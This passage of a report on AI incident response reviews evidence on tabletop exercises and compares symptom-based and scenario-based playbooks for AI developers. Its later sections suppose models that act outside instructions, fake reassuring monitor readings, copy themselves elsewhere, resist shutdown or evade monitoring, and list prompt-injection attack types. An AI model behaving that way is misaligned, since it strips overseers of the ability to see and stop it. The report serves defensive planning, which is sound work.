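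Her list of nine topics for an AI incident response policy could provide subjects for a series of these one-hour exercises. The topics include who makes decisions during an incident, when to keep watching a system and when to step in, and how to preserve affected systems and data as evidence. The invented company had trouble with the first and last of these, and could have discovered both problems in two lunchtime exercises.

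*Learn practical skills TODAY to prepare for AI Incident Response* (Soward, 2025) describes another short format, a workshop built on a card game about computer security. The workshop has a 10-minute briefing, 30 to 60 minutes of play and about 20 minutes of discussion. Its four scenarios include the compromise of a company's research and the manipulation of the company's AI system. The sessions that Švábenský and colleagues ran for 91 students lasted 80 to 90 minutes.

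Hays and White describe a "micro-tabletop", in which a single engineer works through a small scenario every week with a chatbot as facilitator, concentrating on the one system she looks after. She can take as long as she needs and doesn't have to book a meeting room. This could suit the on-call engineers at an AI developer, who need the practice most and are rarely invited to the larger exercise. It also carries a risk that other companies don't face. To make the session realistic, the engineer would have to give the chatbot details of the response plan, and the chatbot may well run on the kind of model that the plan is supposed to contain. A developer could reduce the risk by using an older model with no network access and keeping the transcripts out of its training data.

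## How good is the evidence that exercises improve real responses?

People usually claim that exercises expose faults in plans, make participants more knowledgeable and confident, and improve performance in a real emergency. The evidence for the first claim is good. The evidence for the second is plentiful but mostly weak, and very few researchers have tested the third by following participants from an exercise into a real emergency. Much of the research comes from health services, which occasionally face the emergencies they practise for.

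### Finding faults

In *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?*, Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017) reviewed 86 studies, about three-quarters of them American. The most commonly reported benefits to organisations were finding gaps in plans and having a chance to share lessons.

If an exercise reveals a specific flaw, such as a backup phone number that can only be reached through the login that has just failed, anyone can confirm it without a control group.

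It is much less clear how many faults exercises miss. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that participants in exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa gave them their lowest marks for identifying key gaps.

A company could estimate its own miss rate with a method that biologists use to count fish. Two groups do the same exercise on the same plan without comparing notes. Suppose the first group finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second group caught half of the faults that the first group found, so its 10 are probably about half of all the faults, and the total is about 20. Together the groups found 16 different faults, so about four remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because both groups will notice the obvious faults and overlook the obscure ones.

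### Knowledge and confidence

The most recent review is by Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026). Their *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* covers 13 studies of exercises for people who treat or transport casualties before they reach hospital. Ten recorded participants' reactions, and ten measured learning through knowledge tests or self-ratings. Eight scored performance during the exercise, such as how accurately people sorted casualties by urgency.

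Many of these studies compared participants before and after an exercise but had no comparison group that skipped it. The one randomised trial compared virtual reality with traditional teaching, so it can't show whether an exercise is better than none. It was also the only study to repeat its test after a delay, which was one week.

There is even less research on exercises in computer security. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 of the 140 papers it screened. Three covered the assessment of participants, and only one of these had a structured method, in which observers scored trainees' actions for qualities such as timeliness and accuracy. Six evaluated the exercise itself, none with a specific research method. Five of the six relied mainly on what participants said, and the other counted participants' actions and messages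 in the exercise software.

The same team has since run 25 exercises for 743 people, mostly students, on software that it built. In *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026) report that students were more engaged and worked together better. The sample is large for the field, but the evidence for these benefits comes from questionnaires and the impressions of eight instructors. The team also judged the results itself, and it didn't study how the students responded to real incidents.

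Participants tend to rate exercises highly. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that after one pandemic exercise, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future emergency. They may be right, but they had no way of knowing. Confidence can also do harm if the plan is bad, because people who trust a plan have less reason to check it.

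In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) assessed the quality of 15 studies. Only six gave enough information to satisfy more than half the items on the team's checklist. One of the better studies surveyed participants again after one and six months, which more researchers could easily do.

### Getting better at the exercise

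Prashanth and colleagues distinguish performance during an exercise from behaviour afterwards, because a team can get better at exercises without behaving any better afterwards.

In a typical exercise, for example, the first alert signals an actual incident within the scenario. An on-call engineer who has sat through five tabletops therefore knows that the odd network log at the start matters. On an ordinary night, most odd logs are harmless, and much of her job is to tell which ones aren't. Planners could occasionally write a scenario in which nothing is wrong and see how the group finds that out.

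Exercise software can make the problem worse. Vykopal and colleagues found that exercises on the Czech team's milestone-based platform stalled when trainees missed an action the designer had considered obvious. They also search the platform's records for teams that found a valid but unexpected solution. People who play often may learn to look for the action the designer had in mind.

If a team's scores rise over a year of monthly sessions, its members may have become better responders, or they may have learned how their facilitator thinks. Changing both the facilitator and the type of scenario would help distinguish these explanations.

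### A real attack: Manchester, 2017

The most detailed study of a real emergency comes from Manchester, where a suicide bomber killed 22 people at a concert on 22 May 2017. Two months earlier, the region's health services had held two exercises, Elsa and Socrates. Elsa was a tabletop for 108 people, mainly commanders. Socrates, held a week later, ran in real time. Ambulance staff distributed 187 simulated casualties among hospitals, which then had to manage them. Participants in both exercises rehearsed a new plan for deciding how many patients each hospital should take.

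*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks, nearly all of them in Manchester. Of these, 36 had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The two groups differed clearly on only one of the 18 main measures. Those who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared by their training (an average score of 3.61 against 3.06). The groups gave similar ratings for their own response (4.06 against 3.94) and for coordination, communication and equipment.

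Of the 28 participants who attended the Socrates exercise, 24 said it had made a difference to their ability to respond. Only 5 of the 13 who attended the tabletop said the same, and three of those five had also attended Socrates.

The interviews with 21 responders are more persuasive than the survey because some describe specific actions. One responder reserved operating theatre space for patients with head injuries, as the exercise had taught them to do. Staff had fixed some basic problems with the blood supply in the weeks between the exercise and the attack. Another interviewee said managers would not have used the new distribution plan, which was still in development, without the results from Socrates.

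Skryabina and colleagues overstate their findings when they call them "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. The findings are volunteers' accounts of their own work, given three to seven months later. The similar ratings from staff who had and hadn't taken part in an exercise don't show that the exercises failed, either. Participants guided colleagues who hadn't taken part, which would have helped both groups and hidden some of the benefit.

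This is also the only one of the 13 studies Prashanth and colleagues reviewed that looks at a real attack. They count it as evidence about tabletops, but the scenario they list for it comes from Socrates, which Skryabina and colleagues class as an exercise in which people act. There are also a few self-assessments. For instance, countries in the account from Asia, the Middle East and Africa reported that joint exercises had improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic. None of this is good evidence that a tabletop alone improves a real response.

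A real-time exercise needn't be elaborate, though. Socrates used a fairly simple simulation, the Emergo Train System. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025) found that such simulations can have many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises, at much lower cost.

### Lessons that nobody acted on

The Manchester police had also rehearsed a terrorist attack on a shopping centre, in a May 2016 exercise called Winchester Accord. During the exercise, the force duty officer, the inspector in charge of the early police response, had far more to do than one person could manage. A police inspectorate warned a senior officer about the same problem that year, but the force duty officer was overloaded again on the night of the bombing.

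The public inquiry called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. Greater Manchester Police has admitted that it did not act on lessons from earlier exercises. The exercise had exposed the fault, but the force still hadn't fixed it a year later. The hospitals had corrected their blood supply problems within eight weeks, although that was probably much easier than reorganising a police command.

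In July 2004, officials from about 50 organisations spent a week in Baton Rouge planning for Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans. The scenario predicted more than 60,000 deaths and assumed that many residents would be unable to leave. The participants drafted parts of a plan, but follow-up sessions were delayed, partly for lack of money, and some took place only in the summer of 2005. Hurricane Katrina struck that August. It killed between 1,400 and 1,800 people, far fewer than the scenario had predicted, but thousands waited for days in the flooded city for buses. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) that officials had only partly implemented the lessons of Pam. Responders did use some of the work, including its design for temporary medical sites.

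Crimson Contagion was a 2019 series of exercises, led by the US health department, about a flu pandemic that starts in China. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. Participants couldn't agree on which federal agency was in charge, states were unsure how to request supplies, and American factories couldn't make enough protective equipment. The department had a draft report by October. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, states bid against one another for masks, and the federal lead moved from the health department to FEMA.

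The failure after Pam is harder to excuse. Louisiana and FEMA had 13 months between Pam and Katrina, which was enough time to arrange a bus contract. The health department had about three months between its draft report and the first American COVID-19 case. It couldn't have built a mask industry in that time, but it could have settled who was in charge.

Hindsight also makes both exercises look more prophetic than they were. Officials rehearse many disasters that never happen, and those exercises get little attention afterward. At the time, Pam was one of many warnings competing for the same money.

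### Did exercises save lives in Boston?

The response to the Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April 2013 is the usual example of exercises improving a real response. Two bombs killed three people at the scene and injured more than 260, and everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. The city's emergency services had trained together for years, including in Urban Shield, a 24-hour full-scale exercise held in 2011 and 2012. In *Why Was Boston Strong?* (2014), Leonard, Cole and colleagues at Harvard give much of the credit to this joint planning and practice.

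But Boston also had advantages that had nothing to do with exercises. The bombs went off near a medical tent staffed by doctors and nurses for the runners. Several major trauma centres were within a few miles. The first bomb exploded at 2:49 p.m., shortly before a change of shift, so hospitals had two sets of staff on hand. A city with these advantages might also have done well without exercises.

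The police operation four days later is another reason for caution. Officers from many agencies, including some that had taken part in the exercises, converged on the suburb of Watertown without clear direction. In the gunfight with the suspects, one officer nearly died from a bullet that a colleague probably fired.

The exercises deserve the most credit where people did what they had practised. Ambulance dispatchers had practised spreading the wounded across hospitals so that none had more than it could handle, and they did this in the real response. Like the theatre space in Manchester, this is plausible evidence of an effect, but we can't tell from it how many of the injured would have died without the practice.

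People also tend to credit exercises when a response goes well and blame whoever ignored the lessons when it goes badly, so no outcome can discredit the exercises. Testing whether exercises work requires stating in advance what result would count against them.

### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke argues in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that some plans fail because they are "fantasy documents", written for disasters that organisations have little experience of and little power to control. These plans persuade regulators, the public and sometimes an organisation's own staff that somebody is in control, but they don't help anyone respond. Planners often make them believable by comparing the unfamiliar disaster to a familiar one. American civil defence officials, for example, treated evacuating cities before a nuclear war as a larger version of evacuating them before a hurricane.

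One of Clarke's cases is the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989. The response plan called for equipment to reach a spill within about five hours. The barge meant to carry the equipment was out of service with its gear unloaded, and the barge arrived after about fourteen hours.

An AI developer's plan for loss of control could easily become this kind of document. Nobody has much experience of containing a system that resists containment, regulators and customers want reassurance, and computer intrusion is a convenient comparison. A tabletop can add to the fantasy if the scenario is easy and everyone knows the date in advance, by letting the company say it has tested the plan.

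But one way to tell a working plan from a fantasy is to test it without warning. Phoning the Alaskan terminal on an ordinary night and asking for the barge would have revealed the problem in minutes. UK government guidance, quoted in CREST's *Terrorism-Related Simulations*, treats a plan as unreliable until people have exercised it and shown that it works, because a written plan can create false confidence.

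Another way to check is to follow the corrections listed in after-action reports. These can also give false reassurance if staff close forty easy items and leave open the one that costs money. An outsider should look at which items are still open and whether the same fault recurs, as the problem with the duty officer did in Manchester.

Clarke's argument still holds in one respect. An unannounced test can show that a barge sails on time, but not that any number of barges could clean up 11 million gallons of oil. Similarly, a developer can time how fast its staff revoke credentials and still not know whether revoking them would stop a model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

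### Why the effect is hard to measure

Researchers can't observe how an organisation that held exercises would have handled an emergency without them. They also can't easily compare different organisations. Every hospital in England's health service has to hold a tabletop exercise each year, so there are no hospitals without exercises to compare them with. Where exercises are voluntary, the organisations that hold them probably also have more money and better managers.

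Serious incidents are also too rare for a study to measure reliably whether exercises improve responses. Suppose exercises cut the share of incidents that go badly from 50% to 30%, which would be a large effect. A study would need about 90 incidents with exercises and 90 without to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If ten AI developers each had one serious incident a year, the study would take about 18 years, and the models would have changed greatly long before it ended.

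Unannounced tests are a practical substitute for real incidents. A developer could randomly choose half of its on-call teams to do a tabletop in spring and the rest to do it in autumn. In summer, it would page every team without warning to handle a simulated incident of a type none had practised. Someone who didn't know which teams had done the tabletop would score the results, including how long each team took and whether it preserved the evidence. Researchers have used simulated emergencies in a similar way to test crisis checklists for surgeons.

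The developer should assign whole teams to each group, because people who have done an exercise help the people they work with, as they did in Manchester. Since one company may have only a dozen such teams, several companies would probably have to pool their results.

AI developers are better placed than hospitals to test whether exercises help, because they have many small incidents, such as a leaked test password or a job that ignores a stop command, and their systems record the time of most events to the second. Researchers could compare how quickly teams dealt with these incidents before and after an exercise, using teams still waiting for their exercise as a control group. Speed in small incidents may not carry over to large ones, but it does measure performance in real work.

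An easier method requires only good records. After each exercise, the company lists the faults it found and notes which it has fixed. After the next real incident, someone checks which of the listed faults caused trouble. If only the unfixed ones did, the exercise probably helped. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of exercises, because staff tend to fix the easy faults first, and those might have caused little trouble anyway.

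## Should a playbook cover one scenario or any incident?

Before a company can test a playbook in an exercise, it has to decide what kind to write. It can write separate steps for each scenario, such as stolen weights, a hijacked customer account or an agent that leaves its test environment, or it can write one set of steps for any incident.

A playbook for one scenario is faster to use. Its writers can work out in advance which command stops the job, which lawyer knows the reporting rules and which log is deleted after an hour, so a tired engineer only has to follow the steps. But she has to pick the right playbook first. If she misjudges the incident, she will carry out the wrong steps quickly and confidently, and if nobody foresaw the incident, she will have no playbook.

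A general playbook applies whatever the cause turns out to be, but it can easily leave responders without a next step. For example, "Assess the situation and take appropriate containment measures" is correct advice in every incident, but it doesn't specify which measures are appropriate. General material also makes playbooks longer. According to *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), security playbooks often run to more than 40 pages, many of them on topics that have little to do with the response, such as general security principles. The paper proposes a competing tool, a language model that drafts a two- or three-page plan for the incident at hand, so its criticism of playbooks may be biased. The criticism is still plausible, because responders are unlikely to read 40 pages during an emergency.

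Nuclear operators, surgeons and emergency planners have all faced this choice, and have had much longer to think about it than AI developers.

### Three Mile Island

Before 1979, American nuclear operators mostly used event-based emergency procedures. Each dealt with one kind of accident, such as a broken steam pipe or a leak of cooling water, so operators had to identify the accident before they could find the right steps.

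On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but the valve then stuck open. The operators believed it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close.

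Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Emergency pumps had started automatically to replace it, but the operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the system's pressure. They expected a leak to make the level fall, and their training had stressed that the tank must never fill completely, so they cut back the emergency flow. The level was rising because water was leaving through the top of the tank while steam formed in the reactor. About half of the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident concluded in *The Need for Change* (1979) that the relevant procedures were confusing enough for operators to be able to read them as supporting what they did.

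The operators could have protected the core without finding the stuck valve. Their pressure and temperature readings already showed that the coolant was close to boiling. A rule to keep the emergency pumps running whenever the coolant was that close to boiling would probably have been enough, wherever the water was leaking.

The nuclear industry rewrote its procedures around this idea. In *Guidelines for the Preparation of Emergency Operating Procedures* (1982), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for procedures that let operators keep a plant safe without first diagnosing what had happened. These are called symptom-based procedures because they start from instrument readings. Operators may now cut back emergency cooling only when several readings all indicate that it's safe, including how far the coolant is from boiling.

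Nuclear operators still try to diagnose accidents, though. In the procedures that many plants adopted from the manufacturer Westinghouse, the crew first confirms a short list of actions that suit any emergency shutdown, such as checking that the reactor has stopped and that the safety equipment has power. The crew then answers a series of questions to identify the accident, and moves to a specific procedure if it succeeds. Meanwhile, someone keeps checking a few essential functions in order of priority, starting with whether the chain reaction has stopped and whether the core is being cooled. If one of these is in serious danger, the crew leaves the specific procedure to restore it. A wrong diagnosis therefore does much less harm than it did in 1979, because the crew will usually notice the mistake from the readings.

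The fictional AI developer's rewritten clause 4.2 is also symptom-based because the engineer can stop the run before anyone knows why an agent contacted an outside system.

Symptom-based procedures depend on accurate readings, however. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami cut the power to many of the instruments. When one reactor's water gauge came back, it showed water above the fuel, which according to later analyses was already exposed. An AI developer has the additional problem that the model it is monitoring might learn to produce reassuring readings. The playbook's triggers should therefore rely as far as possible on records that the model can't alter, such as network traffic logged on separate machines.

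### Checklists in the operating room

The best experimental evidence for specific instructions comes from surgery. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Arriaga, Bader and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated crises, including severe allergic reactions, heavy bleeding and cardiac arrest. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its crises with checklists and the other half from memory. The teams missed 6% of the key steps with the checklists and 23% without them. Every team did better with the checklists, and 97% of participants said they would want a checklist used if they were the patient.

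That is a large effect, and the design is much stronger than that of most research on exercises because each team served as its own comparison. However, the participants knew when they had a checklist, the researchers had helped develop the checklists, and the patients were mannequins. The trial is still good evidence that trained people under pressure forget steps they know, and that a short list helps them.

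The trial is weaker evidence for writing one playbook per scenario, because it compared working from checklists with working from memory and did not test a general checklist. Several of the checklists were also organized by symptom. A team whose patient has dangerously low blood pressure can open the low blood pressure page, which gives immediate steps and then lists possible causes. The trial therefore supports short, concrete instructions, which a company can write for a symptom as well as for a diagnosed cause.

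Surgeons also have an easier time diagnosing a crisis. The common surgical crises have been in textbooks for decades, and an allergic reaction looks much the same today as it did in 2013. An AI developer's models change several times a year, so a detailed list of steps for one kind of failure may be out of date before anyone uses it.

### One plan with supplements

Emergency planners use a compromise called all-hazards planning, in which one response structure serves every kind of emergency and short supplements cover particular hazards. FEMA describes it in *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021). A city's basic plan establishes who is in charge. Functional annexes cover tasks such as public warnings, evacuation and shelter, which the city might need in a flood, a fire or a chemical spill. Separate hazard annexes contain only what is different about each hazard. For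 example, the annex for chemical spills would cover decontamination but wouldn't repeat how to open a shelter.

This works because emergencies with very different causes have similar effects. People who have to leave home need a warning, a route and somewhere to sleep, whether they are escaping a flood or a chlorine leak. The effects of AI incidents probably have less in common, since a stolen model and a sabotaged power grid harm different people in different ways. But the developer's tasks are much the same each time. Someone needs the authority to act, responders need a safe way to talk, and staff have to save the logs and inform customers and regulators.

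All-hazards planning also protects against the tendency of scenario lists to reflect whatever frightened planners most recently. In the years after the September 2001 attacks, the US government drew up 15 national planning scenarios, and 12 of them were terrorist attacks. The other three were a hurricane, an earthquake and a flu pandemic.

But the general structure can't replace the supplements. A good evacuation plan doesn't help a doctor who has never treated nerve agent poisoning. Planners can also spend years refining the basic plan and leave the annexes almost empty, because inspectors ask to see the basic plan first.

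### One alarm, three causes

A calculation can show when it is worth acting before anyone knows the cause. All the numbers here are invented.

A monitor at an AI developer reports that one of its coding agents' accounts is sending data to an unfamiliar server. There are three possible causes:

- An engineer has misconfigured a test, and the data is worthless.
- An outsider has stolen the agent's credentials and is using its account.
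- The model is acting outside its instructions.

Each cause eventually calls for different work. For a bad test, staff correct a setting. For a theft, they find out how the thief got in and what else the thief can reach. If the model is responsible, they look for anything the agents have left elsewhere and stop relying on the agents' reports of their own work. But in all three cases, staff can start by copying the logs, pausing the agents on that job, suspending the account's credentials and moving the conversation to a channel that the account can't read.

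Suppose a diagnosis takes four hours, after which the right playbook ends the damage at once. The first steps end the damage in 15 minutes, but the job stays paused until the diagnosis is ready. The pause costs $40,000 in idle computers and delayed work, or about $10,000 an hour.

| Cause | Chance | Damage per hour | Expected loss if staff wait for a diagnosis | Expected loss if staff take the first steps |
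|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured test | 80% | $0 | $0 | $32,000 |
| Stolen credential | 15% | $100,000 | $60,000 | $9,750 |
| Model acting outside its instructions | 5% | $400,000 | $80,000 | $7,000 |
| Total | | | $140,000 | $48,750 |

For example, if staff wait, the loss from a stolen credential is 15% of four hours' damage, or 0.15 × 4 × $100,000 = $60,000. If staff take the first steps, the loss is 15% of the combined cost of the pause and a quarter of an hour's damage, or 0.15 × ($40,000 + $25,000) = $9,750.

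Acting first costs about a third as much as waiting, even though four out of five stops are unnecessary. Even if the first steps prevented only half of the remaining damage, acting first would cost about $114,000, which is still less than waiting.

So far the calculation assumes that the diagnosis is correct. Suppose that one time in five, staff mistake a theft or a misbehaving model for a bad test, and take another eight hours to notice. This adds 0.2 × 8 × $35,000 = $56,000 to the cost of waiting, where $35,000 is the average damage per hour across all three causes. It adds the same amount to the cost of acting first if staff restart the job as soon as they believe a diagnosis. The first steps protect a company against misdiagnosis only if it keeps them in place until someone has ruled out the harmful causes. The restart rule is therefore as important as the stopping rule, as it is for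 emergency cooling in a reactor.

Acting first also isn't worthwhile when nearly all alarms are false. With the same costs and the same proportion of the two harmful causes, the first steps are worthwhile if at least one alarm in 16 is real. A monitor with a worse record needs fixing before it is used to trigger those steps, partly because staff will start to ignore it.

The answer changes when stopping is expensive. Suppose the alarm concerns a model used by thousands of businesses, and withdrawing it costs $500,000 an hour. A four-hour withdrawal would cost $2 million, against $140,000 for waiting, so the company shouldn't withdraw the model on this evidence. It can still copy the logs, change channels and suspend the one account, all of which cost very little. A company that hasn't prepared graduated measures like these has to choose between doing nothing and shutting everything down.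 *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli et al., 2026) recommends preparing them for each AI system in advance. Its example is a way to cut an agent's access to one connected service within minutes, without redeploying the whole application.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), warns that organisations that can control a system but can't see why it is misbehaving tend to take excessive measures. It also expects fixed responses to cause unnecessary downtime, because the systems keep changing after the responses are written.

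Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes a similar rule for much larger emergencies. The damage that justifies a containment measure should be roughly proportional to the damage the measure itself would do. This is sensible, but responders have to apply it to the damage they expect. If they wait until that much harm has occurred, it is too late for containment to prevent it.

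The chance of a disaster is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose a model acting outside its instructions might do $50 million of damage during the four hours. A one-in-a-thousand chance of this adds $50,000 to the expected cost of waiting. A one-in-20 chance adds $2.5 million, and the company should then withdraw even the expensive model. Nobody currently has the evidence to say which probability is closer to the truth, so a company has to choose its threshold by judgement. It should do so before an incident, when nobody is under pressure to restore service.

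### What the AI proposals expect responders to know

Existing proposals for AI playbooks differ most in what a responder must find out before she can use them.

The industry guides are mostly written for responders who can identify the type of attack. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) combines a general plan with a playbook template and six sample playbooks. Responders confirm the incident, classify it by type of attack and then contain it. Four of the six samples cover text or data that an attacker has planted in something the system reads, such as its memory or a document store. Another covers poisoned training data, and the last covers the abuse of cloud credentials. An engineer who sees an assistant giving strange answers may take hours to learn which of these attacks is the cause, if any. None of the samples covers a model that acts outside its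 instructions when no attacker is involved.

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), from a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, has a similar gap. It covers general preparation, then gives specific guidance for attacks on AI systems, their supply chains and outside model providers. But in one of its opening examples, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information about the airline's refund policy without being attacked.

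OWASP also lists signs of an AI incident and signs of an ordinary cyberattack, and a model file that no longer matches its digital fingerprint appears on both lists. Someone may have tampered with the model's behaviour, broken into the storage, or both. The Japanese AI Safety Institute observes that staff often detect an AI incident as a cybersecurity incident, and find out that the AI was involved only when they analyse the cause. If a response plan begins with a choice between an "AI" and a "cyber" playbook, staff will therefore often choose the wrong one.

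The coalition's framework does contain a better starting point. Its first containment measures, such as limiting traffic, blocking users and isolating components, suit almost any incident. The next measures depend on how the system is built. Staff reset the system's memory if it has one and disable any tools it uses. The developer knows the system's design before an incident, so staff can take these measures without waiting for a diagnosis.

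Loss of control is harder to classify than most attacks. Gruetzemacher divides it into adversarial cases, in which a system deliberately undermines human control, and accidental cases, such as many systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. For accidental cases he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that staff can reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. For adversarial cases he recommends an escalation ladder, in which people authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

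Two matrices sort the cases further. The adversarial matrix plots a system's capability against how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. It distinguishes a "nuisance rogue", which resists shutdown but poses no serious containment problem, from a highly capable system that has just escaped and has a short time to establish itself. The accidental matrix replaces capability with how fast events unfold and how tightly the systems are linked. The three classes of response range from measures that affect at most a single data centre to shutting down power across whole regions. A developer acting alone can use little beyond the mildest class.

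The matrices are useful for choosing which scenarios to rehearse, but they have a serious weakness during an incident. Gruetzemacher admits that the framework doesn't explain how to tell an adversarial case from an accidental one, and one of his accidental scenarios even involves systems whose combined behaviour looks like a deliberate attack. Staff who mistake an accident for an attack prolong the outage unnecessarily, but the opposite mistake leads them to reset the circuit-breaker and give the system back its access. Until they know which it is, it is safer to stop the system as fast as a circuit-breaker would and restart it as cautiously as the ladder requires.

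Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort loss of control by its outcome instead. A "deviation" does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, perhaps very expensive, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), using economic impact as a stand-in for both.

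These degrees could stop people from describing every odd output as a loss of control, which the team worries would make officials sceptical of real warnings. They are less useful in the first hour, because all three could begin with the same alarm and nobody knows yet how severe or persistent the incident will be. What Stix and colleagues call a playbook is also mainly about prevention. It recommends giving a system only the tools and permissions it needs for its task, which also helps responders later because an agent with fewer permissions is easier to contain.

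Developers still have to decide when the response should begin. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. The lack of thresholds is the most important gap in symptom-based playbooks. Engineers used the physics of boiling water to set the temperature at which a nuclear operator acts, but AI developers have no comparable theory for choosing how many suspicious uploads should trigger a response.

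*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a blog post presented as an early proposal, divides the response into overlapping periods. In the first six hours, staff preserve evidence, separate what they observed from what they think it means, and pause access to the model where possible. Outside evaluators then check the company's account, officials decide what trade-offs society should accept, and by the third day public communication has become part of containment.

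This proposal is the easiest for a responder to start using, because she only needs to know that something odd has happened. Recording observations separately from explanations is also an easy way to guard against misdiagnosis, since a wrong explanation is easier to abandon if nobody has logged it as fact. But six hours is far too long to leave the order of the first steps open. If an agent is still sending data out, pausing it matters more than completing the record. The proposal also gives no threshold for when the six hours begin.

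*Expect the unexpected*, a Google presentation by Kumakaw, outlines a very general plan for responding to generative AI incidents, organised around four functions: coordinate, communicate, control and connect. The people responsible keep a single shared record of events, assemble the teams, set priorities and look for links between products. These jobs exist in any incident, and people often neglect them in the confusion. The slides don't give a point at which to restrict a model, so a team would need other instructions for that.

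It is also uncertain how much effort all this deserves. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 14 experts at a workshop to score possible AI security projects, and seven others to judge how difficult each would be. Incident response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but missed the top ten for importance. The cost-effectiveness score accounts for the effort required and how much work is already under way, so the experts apparently think playbooks are an improvement that takes fairly little effort but isn't vital. The sample is small, and several of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services. Those conflicts of interest matter more for other items, such as red-teaming standards, which came second.

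Gekker and colleagues want playbooks for different roles, such as the developer of a model and the companies that use it. They also want exercises and studies to validate the playbooks before many organisations adopt them. The case for the designs described here rests mostly on argument, so they need validation.

### A layered playbook

The best design for an AI developer is probably close to the nuclear one. It begins with one page of first steps that apply to any alarm on an agreed list. Staff save the records they can copy quickly, restrict the affected system with the narrowest control that would work, suspend its credentials and move to a separate communication channel. The page should name the commands, the people and the phone numbers, because the surgical trial suggests that concrete instructions are what help. It should also give a different first restriction for each important system,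 since pausing a training job and withdrawing a product have very different consequences.

While some staff look for the cause, someone not involved in the diagnosis answers a few questions every 15 minutes or so. Can the company still stop the system? Does it know where every copy is running? Do records from separate machines agree with the monitoring dashboard? Are the responders' messages still private? If an answer becomes "no" or "we don't know", the team deals with that before continuing with any scenario playbook. This check is meant to catch a wrong diagnosis, and most AI proposals lack it.

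Responders use a scenario playbook once they have strong evidence for a cause. It can be short, like a city's hazard annex, because the first page has already covered the common steps.

A scenario should have its own playbook if it needs something the common steps don't provide and responders can recognise it early enough to use the playbook. Weight theft qualifies because pausing a system does nothing about a stolen copy, and the company needs contacts at cloud providers and the police that it has to arrange in advance. Severe misuse involving a pathogen also qualifies, because only a specialist can judge how dangerous the text is, and the company has to limit who reads it. An agent that saves notes to a public website doesn't need a separate playbook, since the common steps cover it. The coalition's four samples about planted text could probably be combined into one playbook with a short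 section for each place the text might be.

A model that deliberately evades its monitoring is a more difficult case. It needs special precautions, but staff might not recognise the evasion until it is too late for a separate playbook to help. The easiest of these precautions therefore belong on the common first page, so that staff take them in every incident. For example, responders could always use a channel that no agent can read, and never rely on the suspect model to analyse its own logs. Harmless incidents would take slightly longer to resolve, but the delay is acceptable.

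A company also has to limit its playbooks to the number it has time to rehearse. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a tabletop every quarter with a different type of scenario each time. At that rate, a company with six playbooks rehearses each one every 18 months. A company with 24 needs six years to get through them all, and by then the systems they describe will probably have been replaced. A developer that can't rehearse a playbook at least every year or two should probably reduce it to a paragraph in another playbook.

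Companies can easily test whether a scenario is recognisable by giving several on-call engineers the first ten minutes of logs from a past or simulated incident and asking each one separately which playbook they would open. If the engineers disagree, the response can't start from that scenario's playbook, however good it is.

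## What can AI developers learn from radiological emergency response?

A symptom-based playbook needs measurement thresholds that trigger action, and AI developers haven't agreed on any. Radiological emergency response has had such thresholds for more than forty years, with time limits for acting on them and a government programme that checks whether people can meet those limits. The field covers accidents at nuclear power plants, lost or stolen radioactive sources, and bombs that scatter radioactive material. Its international standard is *Preparedness and Response for a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency* (2015), usually called GSR Part 7, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sponsors jointly with 12 other organisations. Most of the numbers below come from the American rules, which are more detailed.

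### Four classes of emergency

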